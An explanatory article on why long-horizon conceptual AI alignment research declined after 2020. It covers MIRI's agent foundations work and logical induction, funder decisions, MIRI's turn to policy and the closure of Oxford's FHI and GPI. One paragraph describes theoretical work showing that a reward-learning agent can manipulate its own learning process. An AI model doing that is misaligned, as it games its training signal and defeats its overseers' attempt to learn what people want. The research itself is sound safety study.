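# The decline of long-horizon conceptual alignment research since 2020: its extent and causes

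## What is conceptual alignment research?

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. This is difficult partly because developers don't write a system's goals directly. They choose a training target, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system in many small steps until it scores well on that target. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the finished system pursues the target itself rather than something that coincided with it during training. In the *2018 Update* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, Nate Soares and other staff compared this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and ended up with people who use birth control. Choosing the target is also hard, and the institute's first research agenda, reproduced in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research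 agenda*, notes the difficulty of specifying concretely what "beneficial behavior" means.

Conceptual alignment research mainly produces definitions, arguments and theory, while empirical alignment research involves training, testing or inspecting existing AI models. It can take many years to tell whether conceptual work has succeeded, and since about 2020 several of the institutions that did this work have stopped doing it or closed.

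One of Soares's examples of a conceptual question is what it means for a system to reason about the real world. Some alignment problems seem to arise only in systems that do this. The chess computer Deep Blue reasoned only about a board, which is one reason nobody worried that it would take over the world. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world requires. It can't require a correct theory of the universe, because ancient humans reasoned well about their surroundings without knowing any physics. We would still need to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as a representation of reality when a chessboard does not. The answer would be a definition, which more tests on Deep Blue would not supply.

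MIRI calls the intended product "deconfusion", meaning that people become able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares illustrates this with infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. A student today isn't, because Georg Cantor and others worked out coherent concepts that anyone can now learn. MIRI hoped that deconfusion would let future developers see the problem of building a safe system clearly in time to solve it, though it did not expect the results to be direct instructions for building one.

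Researchers define conceptual work differently. adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, divided the whole field into conceptual and applied research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, used "conceptual" more narrowly, for whatever neither experiments nor formal methods can check. Carlsmith's definition excludes mathematical proofs, which the broader definition used here includes. The line between conceptual and empirical work is also blurry. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader objected that ordinary experimental science relies heavily on conceptual progress, citing widely differing published measurements of how fast the brain reabsorbs its chemical messengers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that researchers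 have to work out what the disagreements within alignment are before they can measure how its competing aims conflict.

### Three kinds of work

The label covers three bodies of work with different methods, and a loss in one need not be a loss in the others.

Agent foundations is the attempt to describe mathematically how agents reason and choose when they are part of the world they act in. MIRI began this research, and much of it is now called "embedded agency". In classical models, the agent is outside the world, can hold a complete model of it, and acts on it through fixed controls, much like a person playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when the agent is a physical part of its environment, and so smaller than the thing it must model. It sorts them into four areas: how such an agent should make decisions, how it can model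 a world that contains it, how it can hand tasks to successors it can trust, and how it can keep its own parts from working against each other.

Researchers working on a broader theory of learning systems try to prove things about machines that learn from data or reward. One example is "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online", by Stuart Armstrong with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind. It shows how an agent that is supposed to be learning what people want can manipulate the learning process, and under which conditions it cannot. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, falls between this kind of theory and agent foundations. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses and does well if the truth is on the list, but a reasoner smaller than its world can't count on the truth being there. MIRI (2020) describes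 infra-Bayesianism as a framework for reasoning when the true environment may be missing from the list, and Kosoy hoped it would let researchers apply learning theory to problems that had seemed beyond it.

At Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) worked on philosophy and strategy. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, written at FHI, gave many readers their first coherent account of the risk. A GPI paper by Dale and Saad, *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, applies an old argument from moral philosophy to the question of which values an AI system ought to have. The argument is that we should trust our values less if natural selection explains them. Work like this resembles academic philosophy far more than MIRI's mathematics, although some people worked with both groups. Armstrong, for one, was a researcher at FHI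 and an associate of MIRI at the same time.

### A worked example: logical induction

Nobody knows the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰, and no computer can find it in a reasonable time. Most people asked to guess would give each of the ten digits a chance of about one in ten. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, used this example to explain to mathematicians a problem that is harder than it sounds. The digit is fixed, not random, so the problem is to say what "one in ten" describes and why it is a better answer than "nine in ten".

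Standard probability theory does not allow for such a guess. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose that some far-off digit of π is a 7. In formal logic a true statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "this digit is a 7", and a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what it believes, which no person or machine does. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted a replacement that would cover AI systems that have to predict what a computer program will do, or what they themselves will conclude after more thought.

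Their idea was to treat beliefs as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner who gives φ a probability of 50% is offering to buy or sell that share at 50 cents (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work). The full definition has four parts.

- **Prices.** On each day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ), between 0 and 1, for every sentence φ of a formal language.
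- **Proofs.** A slow process announces theorems. Dₙ is the finite set of sentences it has announced by day n, and the set never shrinks.
- **Traders.** A trader T has a strategy Tₙ for each day, which looks at all prices so far and buys or sells shares. The trader is efficient if a computer can work out Tₙ in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
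- **Worlds.** A world W labels every sentence true or false, in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with Dₙ. W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is what the trader's cash and shares add up to by day n if W is the real one.

A trader *exploits* the prices if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W any world that agrees with Dₙ }

has a floor but no ceiling. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits its prices. In words, no polynomial-time trader can make unbounded gains from the reasoner while risking only bounded losses.

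Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day t, the trader has risked at most 50 × t cents by then. Every later share costs 50 cents and is immediately worth a dollar, so the trader's gains grow without limit and the reasoner fails the test. A trader can also profit without knowing what is true. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ has one, and the reasoner sells φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10.

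A reasoner who satisfies the criterion cannot ignore any mathematical pattern that a fast program can spot, because a trader could use the pattern to make money from them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner's prices converge, since a trader could otherwise repeatedly buy low and sell high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can write out an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof is not found until much later. For digits of π that are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

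An algorithm that meets the criterion lists every efficient trader, gives each a budget, and merges them into a single "supertrader" in which traders further down the list carry less weight. Each day it searches for prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist only because a trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price if a trader bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above. A trader that has to shift gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

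### How long it took, and what alignment gained

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, 66 years before their paper. Haim Gaifman defined consistent probabilities for sentences of logic in 1964. Ian Hacking proposed weaker standards for limited reasoners in 1967, and Abram Demski found an algorithm in 2012 whose probabilities eventually become consistent, though not promptly. MIRI began full-time technical research only in 2013, three years before the paper.

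According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the team had identified two abilities that a good reasoner should have: recognising patterns in what is provable, such as two claims that exclude each other, and recognising statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π. Simple algorithms could achieve each ability separately, but to the team's surprise, the algorithms seemed incompatible. The last step came when Scott Garrabrant, trying to achieve both at once, arrived at the market criterion.

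The result gave alignment researchers a precise model of a reasoner who has not thought everything through. MIRI hoped it would help with systems that learn what people want by watching them. Such a system needs some model of people who miss the consequences of what they know, so that it doesn't conclude that a person who plays a losing move at chess wanted to lose. Two years later, MIRI described the result as a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, but not a full answer.

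Nobody can use logical induction to train or test an actual system. Its inventors call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, and there is no computable formula for how long the price of a provable sentence will take to come close to $1. Nor can anyone direct it at a question that matters. The philosopher David Corfield, commenting under Yuan's article, thought this left out much of the interest, because he wanted an explanation of mathematicians' reasoned hunches about particular conjectures. The paper also leaves open how to reason about the logically impossible, which matters a good deal to agent foundations. When an agent that is a fixed program considers an action it will not take, it has to work out what would follow if its program gave an output that it does not give.

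### Why milestones are scarce

Conceptual alignment research can consist largely of finding out which question to ask. Unlike the funders of a vaccine trial, its funders may not know beforehand what success would look like. In the study of reasoning about unproved mathematics, Garrabrant and colleagues write, "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers had instead collected properties that a good reasoner ought to have, and the paper lists seventeen. No team could have promised a funder all of them, because no computable method can be consistent in the limit and also become certain of every general claim as it sees more and more examples. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm for just two of the properties, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it. They then found that ten others followed, which nobody could have put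 in a project plan.

A definition that turns out wrong usually yields no theorem, so its author has little to publish and someone else may well try it again. Some early steps towards logical induction appeared on a specialist web forum, but from 2018 MIRI kept most new research private by default. When it reported in 2020 that its main new line of work had "largely failed", outsiders learned little about which ideas it had tried.

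Even the written steps were hard for outsiders to assess. In 2016 MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), reviewed five of MIRI's recent results. Two of them were the separate halves of the puzzle, a paper on keeping beliefs roughly consistent and a paper on learning statistical frequencies. The fifth was logical induction itself, but MIRI had not written it up and asked for confidentiality, so only two reviewers saw it, in person. The review drew on four technical advisers and eight outside academics, and the programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. With one or two exceptions, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and they compared the total to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5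 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000.

MIRI had predicted this, telling the funder that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, probably regardless of whether it had made real progress. That seems a fair description of the difficulty, but it is an awkward defence because it gives a sceptic no way to tell whether a group is making progress.

A year later, Open Philanthropy changed course. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because one outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research's value. Logical induction is easier to evaluate than most work in the field, because it produced theorems that any competent logician can check. But no proof can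 settle whether the definition behind those theorems is the right one for alignment.

### How funders pay for it

Most of MIRI's money comes from grants, which a funder gives for a stated purpose or period and then decides whether to renew. Some grants pay for a particular project. Others provide unrestricted funding, often called general support, which a group may spend on any work it judges best. The 2017 grant to MIRI was general support. This kind of funding suits research whose question may change halfway, but the funder has to trust the group's judgement because there is no agreed product to inspect at the end.

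A research group can depend on very few funding decisions. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, more than two thirds of the total MIRI received that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed largely by the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, gave $903,000, and everyone else gave about $1.1 million.

A more basic obstacle for very small groups is that a project with no legal entity of its own cannot easily receive a grant or employ anyone. It can use a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money on its behalf. Open Philanthropy made a grant along these lines, giving $100,000 over two years through MIRI to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI. If a sponsor closes or ends the arrangement, the project has to find another before it can accept new money, even if funders are willing to give it.

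## Why did MIRI give up its research programme?

MIRI gave up two research programmes, and its leaders cited much the same reason both times: the work was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left before AI surpassed human ability. In December 2020 they withdrew their main effort from an engineering-heavy programme that they had begun in 2017 and kept mostly private. Agent foundations, which was older and more public, continued until June 2024, when MIRI parted with the team that worked on it. People often confuse the two programmes, but MIRI meant the engineering one when it wrote in 2020 that its research had "largely failed".

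### Agent foundations, 2013 to 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), the institute then spent several years building communities of people concerned about human survival, and made agent foundations its focus in 2013.

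MIRI started with theory because, according to the agenda reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, it believed researchers could already do theoretical work that would make aligned systems easier to design later. They could study how a smarter-than-human machine ought to reason before anyone had built one.

In March 2017 Nate Soares, who led MIRI, forecast how much progress it would make that year in each area of its public research. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists the forecasts beside ratings for the previous two years, on a scale from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress").

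| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved mathematics, and about a world that contains the reasoner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about successors smarter than oneself | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors in a system's design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what a system should value | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI rated its own work, so the numbers are better evidence of how its leaders felt about the research than of what it achieved. They were pleased with the area that produced logical induction but expected much less from it in future, partly because they planned to spend fewer hours on it. They had made little progress on the two problems at the bottom of the table, which are closest to the design of an actual system. Soares's earlier forecasts had also been far off. For 2016 he had predicted a 1 for reasoning about successors, which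 got a 4, and a 3 for tolerating errors, which got a 1.

Meanwhile MIRI's senior staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most fields, sooner than they had before. They pointed to the money and talent flowing into AI, and to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that went from losing to the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best within months. It had needed no great new idea, which suggested that other human abilities might be matched as easily. As a group, the staff still put a medium-to-high probability on nobody having built AGI by 2035, but their shorter timelines favoured research that could produce results sooner.

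### The programme that began in 2017

The new programme grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Developers build today's AI systems by gradient descent, an automatic process of many small adjustments, and find it hard to work out what the finished system is doing. MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent with a foundation that would apply just as broadly but that people could understand and direct from the start. Its researchers also looked for parts of thinking that they could make fully transparent, and they turned some alignment problems into software so they could experiment on them. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

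The programme's purpose was still conceptual. Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by this work either, and that the new methods would not be used to classify images any time soon. The software was meant to test the researchers' intuitions and give them a clearer understanding of alignment.

The new research also looked likely to solve a staffing problem. Until then, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire unusual mathematicians who needed little supervision and shared its taste in problems. The new work could use good engineers from many backgrounds. In December 2017 MIRI (2017) set out to hire about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers, and expected its budget to rise from about $1.9 million that year to $3.5 million in 2019. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) counts three new researchers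 since that announcement, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and predicts six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Spending grew faster than planned, to at least $5.4 million in 2019.

Meanwhile, MIRI continued its work on agent foundations. In 2018 Soares called it a continuing "major focus" and described the new directions as a new approach to the same confusions. He also said of the new directions that "none of us expect this research to die soon."

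### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI first kept the new work private as a temporary measure, at least until late 2017. In 2018 it adopted a general policy of "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because releasing them would make AI safer.

One reason was MIRI's fear that its research might help people build dangerous systems sooner. Soares argued that if alignment theory resembled interval arithmetic, which tracks how large rounding errors could be and makes results more trustworthy without speeding up the computer, MIRI should share it as widely as possible. But a successful theory might instead have consequences like those of probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI saw no way to predict which comparison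 would fit.

The fear also made it harder to think. Researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Soares also preferred to spend his time on research rather than writing. He argued that few outsiders shared MIRI's confusions, so few would benefit from unfinished attempts to resolve them. He compared this work to the notebooks that the physicist Michael Faraday filled with what he understood about electromagnetism. Most scientists, in Soares's view, did well to wait until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed that understanding into equations.

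MIRI expected its secrecy policy to make researchers harder to recruit and assess, reduce outside criticism, and make it hard for donors to tell whether the work deserved support. It went ahead because money was less of a constraint than before. The policy soon affected agent foundations as well as the secret programme. While working on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original form of "tiling agents", an older problem of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons much as it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and added that he wasn't putting much time into papers.

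### What failed in 2020

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new programme, but also disappointment at the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was so hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't settle the question because they had not seen the research.

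MIRI gave up the programme partly because progress was too slow. Soares described alignment as a field "working under a deadline", in which a group should drop slow work and look for something with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a group that expected to have fifty years might have continued on the same evidence. Some of the programme's staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others explored different ideas.

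MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and expected that whatever they tried next would look unlike the approaches popular elsewhere. They did not conclude that someone else had a better method, so the failure of 2020 is poor evidence that they came to favour empirical research over conceptual research.

MIRI continued its work on agent foundations. Its two favourite public results of 2020, infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's framework of Cartesian frames, were both theoretical. In Garrabrant's framework, the boundary between agent and world depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation, whereas classical models take it as given. A mathematician can therefore describe the same situation as containing different agents, or agents made of smaller ones. That year Abram Demski, another member of the team, also published new work on probability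 and on how machines might learn norms.

MIRI called the following period one of "regrouping". It considered hosting many approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or pursuing the ideas of the 2017 programme in another form. None of these became its main work. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for better plans, debated with other researchers and wrote up its general views, while supporting agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and nobody tried to enlarge it.

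In those years, MIRI argued that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. It also argued that most researchers either worked on questions away from the central difficulties or assumed those difficulties away. In late 2021, Yudkowsky described the situation as "incredibly grim".

### Could MIRI have afforded to continue?

MIRI gave up the 2017 programme in 2020, when it spent more than in any other recent year. That December, it expected its spending for the year to be slightly over $7.4 million, up from an earlier estimate of $6.8 million. Most of the difference came from the COVID-19 pandemic, during which it moved staff out of Berkeley to more rural places. It later put the year's spending at $7.7 million.

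Its income was also strong, reaching about $6.4 million by December, most of it from Open Philanthropy. MIRI held no winter fundraiser, saying that it already had good support and wanted firmer plans to show donors first. Large gifts in 2021 and a smaller research programme then made further fundraisers unnecessary for several years. Spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

MIRI was still financially comfortable when it parted with its theorists. It expected to have $16 million in reserves at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. Most of this was in stocks and bonds, which had done well that year, and MIRI had also spent less than planned, so it called off its fundraiser.

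Given these figures, MIRI is unlikely to have abandoned theory because it could no longer pay for it. Funders can influence research in other ways, and Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI's results went back to 2016. But in both 2020 and 2024 MIRI had money, and its leaders chose to spend it on something else.

### The turn to policy

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. By then Malo Bourgon, previously its chief operating officer, had become chief executive, and Soares had become president. MIRI now put policy first. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could secure them. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Communications would support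 the policy work, and research would probably come third.

MIRI gave two reasons, only one of which was about research. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that AGI would require few or no new ideas. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one estimate of 52. In 2017, six years before the poll, the group had thought it quite likely that AGI would not exist by 2035.

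The other reason was that the public had turned out to be more receptive than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and for a week it was the most visited page on the magazine's site. The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI still considered its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to do so.

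MIRI gave up its research partly because public interest in AI risk in 2023 had made an alternative more promising. Without that interest, MIRI's leaders would have been just as pessimistic about alignment but would have had less reason to stop working on it.

Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at all at humanity's present level of intelligence. They thought researchers should instead find ways to make people smarter, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Someone who holds this view has little reason to fund agent foundations even if there is plenty of time. Others at MIRI were more hopeful about research, and some readers of the announcement thought the institute was giving up after very few serious attempts.

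Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the announcement, agreeing that a push on policy could help in the short term but arguing that over a longer period research was what MIRI did best. Thiergart wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to aim its technical work at regulation, for example by using its experience with agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks for safety standards. Regulators still had to work out what to measure, and Thiergart thought careful technical arguments would persuade government advisers and AI company leaders more than philosophical arguments made to the public would. Thiergart also doubted that large regulatory victories would come within one to three years.

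MIRI took up part of this proposal. In April 2024, Harlan Stewart announced a new technical governance team in MIRI's newsletter. The team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and planned to grow to between five and eight people by the end of the year. It would study the technical details of how regulation could work, look for weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies and advise policymakers. This research required people who understood AI, but it was very different from work on the theory of agents.

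### The end of the agent foundations team

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and acted as its sponsors within the institute. As AI advanced, they had grown more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in the time available, and had turned to other priorities. MIRI described some of the team's work as "stellar". Farewell notices are usually kind, so this is weak evidence of MIRI's opinion of the work, but it fits the stated reason, which was a lack of time rather than poor quality.

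The leaders had considered keeping the team connected to MIRI, either by giving it a different focus or by making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, as MIRI already was for AI Impacts. As a sponsored group, the team would have depended on restricted funding, meaning money that donors gave only for its work. The leaders instead decided that parting ways "made the most sense", and they published no further explanation.

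Their pessimism explains why they didn't want to pay for the research, but it doesn't explain as well why they wouldn't host a team that other people paid for. A host has to administer the money and answer for how the project uses it, and a group campaigning for a halt to AI development may not want to be responsible for a research team with separate aims. MIRI did not say whether these considerations mattered.

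The decision also fits poorly with MIRI's new strategy, which was to get governments to halt AI development until people understood it much better. A long halt would have given slow theoretical research the time it lacked, and somebody would have had to do that research for the halt to be useful. Soares and Yudkowsky's answer was to make people smarter first. Anyone who doubted that plan had reason to keep the theorists at work if a halt succeeded.

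Demski wrote in August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He said that dealing with the decision and then looking for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year, and that he had not yet found funding.

### MIRI since 2024

By the end of 2024 MIRI had concluded that alignment research, its own and other people's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It was unsure whether the people who had funded its theoretical research would also fund a campaign. The case for the campaign was simpler to explain, which might attract donors, but MIRI had not asked the public for money since 2019.

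In 2025, MIRI ran a fundraiser with a target of $6 million to support what it now called raising an alarm about the race to build superintelligent AI (MIRI, 2025). According to MIRI, small donors gave $1.8 million and the SFF added $1.6 million in matching funds, which left it well short. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) records two large gifts that followed, $2.9 million from a single donor who got in touch in January 2026 and offered to cover the shortfall, and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. About 350 people gave to the fundraiser itself. The 155 who had supported MIRI before provided 62% of the money, so a good part of its old following had stayed with it through its change of direction.

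The institute has put most of its effort into persuasion and policy. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. That November, the MIRI Technical Governance Team released an example of an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research. In 2026, a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted six of the team's papers. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduces AI StopWatch, a service where MIRI's writers post daily news and commentary about AI. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will stay for MIRI's main argument.

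MIRI still does some technical alignment research. Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications before leaving in early 2026, wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) that the institute had never stopped, though this research was now a much smaller part of its work. She added that the world would still need a technical solution because nobody at MIRI wanted to halt AI research forever. Little of this work is publicly visible. In early December 2026, the six newest posts on MIRI's blog were all about policy or outreach, including a memo on AI agents that people may soon be unable to switch off, a collection of Chinese statements on AI governance, and an offer of a thousand free copies of the book.

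## Why did two Oxford institutes close?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University closed on 16 April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from hiring or raising funds in 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. FHI wanted to continue and had the money to do so, whereas MIRI's leaders chose to end their own research programmes. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a younger group in the same faculty, closed at the end of July 2025. GPI, its main funder and the university have not given a public reason.

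### How FHI grew

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study the biggest questions about humanity's future. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in all, funded its first three years. Bostrom at first had only three salaried researchers, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, who wrote the report, was one of the three, and he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

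FHI's first major project, on the ethics of improving human abilities with drugs and other technology, had European Union funding. Researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and they took on some less relevant topics for the funding. AI became a main subject only gradually. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to human survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. While Bostrom was writing it, FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Dewey later assessed MIRI's agenda for Open Philanthropy.

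By Sandberg's figures, FHI's three main sources of money before 2016 gave it little more than £4 million in a decade. About 60% came from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had endowed, 20% from private donors, and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were putting the whole industry at risk by relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophes.

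After *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, FHI received much larger grants. Its researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of AI, and €2 million from the European Research Council. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million, which it expected FHI to use mainly for building up its reserves and hiring (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. The programme grew into FHI's largest team. In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore. Another new team worked on biological threats. Shortly before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. A floor plan from October 2019 shows its offices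 at their fullest.

### The grant it could not spend

In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) up to £13.3 million, about three times what those three sources had provided in the institute's first decade. It was the largest donation in the faculty's history. FHI announced that £6 million was committed up front and the rest depended on hiring. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives the maximum as £13.4 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had committed about $12.3 million, roughly 70% of that maximum, by its last update in January 2021.

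These terms made FHI unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze. The money was largely for people, so FHI had to make appointments both to spend what it already had and to claim the rest. Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant stayed unspent, first because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then because it imposed hiring freezes. Nobody has published the unspent amount.

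Open Philanthropy set the grant aside for work on AI risk, biosecurity and what FHI called macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. Sandberg calls the money "generous and unrestricted", which doesn't quite match the funder's description. The largest shares were for the Research Scholars Programme, the biosecurity researchers and Dafoe's governance team. Technical alignment research was not among them, so FHI's theorists would probably have received only a small part of the money even if the faculty had allowed every appointment.

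Open Philanthropy continued to support FHI after the freeze began. In 2021 it recommended another $3.1 million over two years for the Research Scholars Programme. It also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative costs, sent through a separate charity, Effective Ventures. But FHI lacked permission to hire, which more money could not fix.

### From the freeze to the closure

Relations with the faculty were poor well before 2020. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting it into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails. FHI's administrators jokingly made this a unit of work called "the Oxford".

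Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history in the magazine *Asterisk*, that the freeze came late in 2020 and shocked the staff. FHI could not take on new employees or research scholars, although the university sometimes negotiated exceptions. Sandberg writes that the faculty imposed the freeze and that it also covered fundraising. GPI could still recruit, so the freeze did not apply to the whole faculty.

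In 2021 the AI governance team left Oxford to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. The team had been FHI's largest, and a hiring freeze prevented Bostrom from replacing the people who had gone.

That August, Cotton-Barratt resigned as well. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff and some of the institute's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but had "set us back administratively by about a year".

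FHI also lost Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the institute had as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator.

Two scandals followed. FHI had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed, exposing a huge fraud. FHI staff were among the people who had travelled to the Bahamas that summer, while Bankman-Fried was planning his giving there. In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In it he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had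 used a racial slur. He called the email disgusting and apologised, but some FHI staff thought the apology insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

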